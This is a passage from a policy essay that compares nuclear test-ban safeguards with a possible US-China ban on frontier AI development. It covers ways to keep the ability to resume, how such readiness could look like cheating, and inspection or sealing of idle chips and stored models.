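The ability to resume nuclear testing also gave the United States less leverage than it might seem. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports specialists' view that if the country held full tests again, others would do the same and could catch up with American knowledge. A threat to resume is weak if the other side would gain more from a return to testing. This is less of a problem for AI while the United States is ahead, but it would become a bigger one as that lead disappeared.

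### Insurance or preparation to cheat

An American AI ban could have four similar safeguards. Researchers would continue permitted work, especially on safety. The government would fund laboratories that kept a core of experienced staff. It would store the most advanced permitted models securely and keep enough chips in working order to resume development. It would also spend more on finding secret projects in China.

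The country could also hold rehearsals. Medalia quotes a Navy official, Barry Hannah, who suggested preparing a shaft every year and lowering a dummy nuclear device into it, so that staff would remember how to run a test. The AI equivalent might be an annual training run on a large cluster, using a model too weak to be dangerous.

Beijing might not regard keeping the ability to resume as insurance. Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of deception for keeping its nuclear test programme ready during negotiations, and two years later he promised the Senate that the United States would do much the same. Both governments had sensible reasons to stay ready and could see why this alarmed the other side.

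Ambiguous announcements make this worse. After President Trump's 2025 order to test "on an equal basis", some people feared he meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that later statements from the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question. Even research on detecting secret tests can look suspicious. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to help detect the muffled nuclear tests that China allegedly conducts in secret. A Chinese analyst could easily wonder what else the Americans were learning from it.

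The Soviet Union accepted the 1963 treaty even though the Joint Chiefs had described their safeguards in open hearings. It could do so without much risk because an atmospheric nuclear test is very hard to hide. American bomber crews could rehearse tests all year, but the United States would get none of the benefits of a real one.

Forbidden training could begin on a cluster of AI chips without any outward sign. The United States would need the same chips, staff and stored models to cheat as it would to respond to Chinese cheating. China would probably find an annual rehearsal of resuming training especially worrying, since a forbidden training run might look just like one.

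The United States could reduce the suspicion by letting Chinese inspectors watch the idle chips and stored models and promising to give notice before using them. But a notice period slows the response to cheating. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months, and a two-month delay shortens it by eight. Seals that immediately show when someone has switched on the chips would be better, because they would warn China without making American companies wait.

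Some of the four safeguards would alarm China more than others. Better monitoring doesn't help a country build superintelligence, and China could share in much of the safety research. If Washington mainly wanted to reassure Beijing, it could adopt those two and give up its spare chips and staff. To keep the threat to resume, it would also need the chips and staff, and it would have to accept Chinese inspectors so that keeping them didn't look like preparation to cheat.
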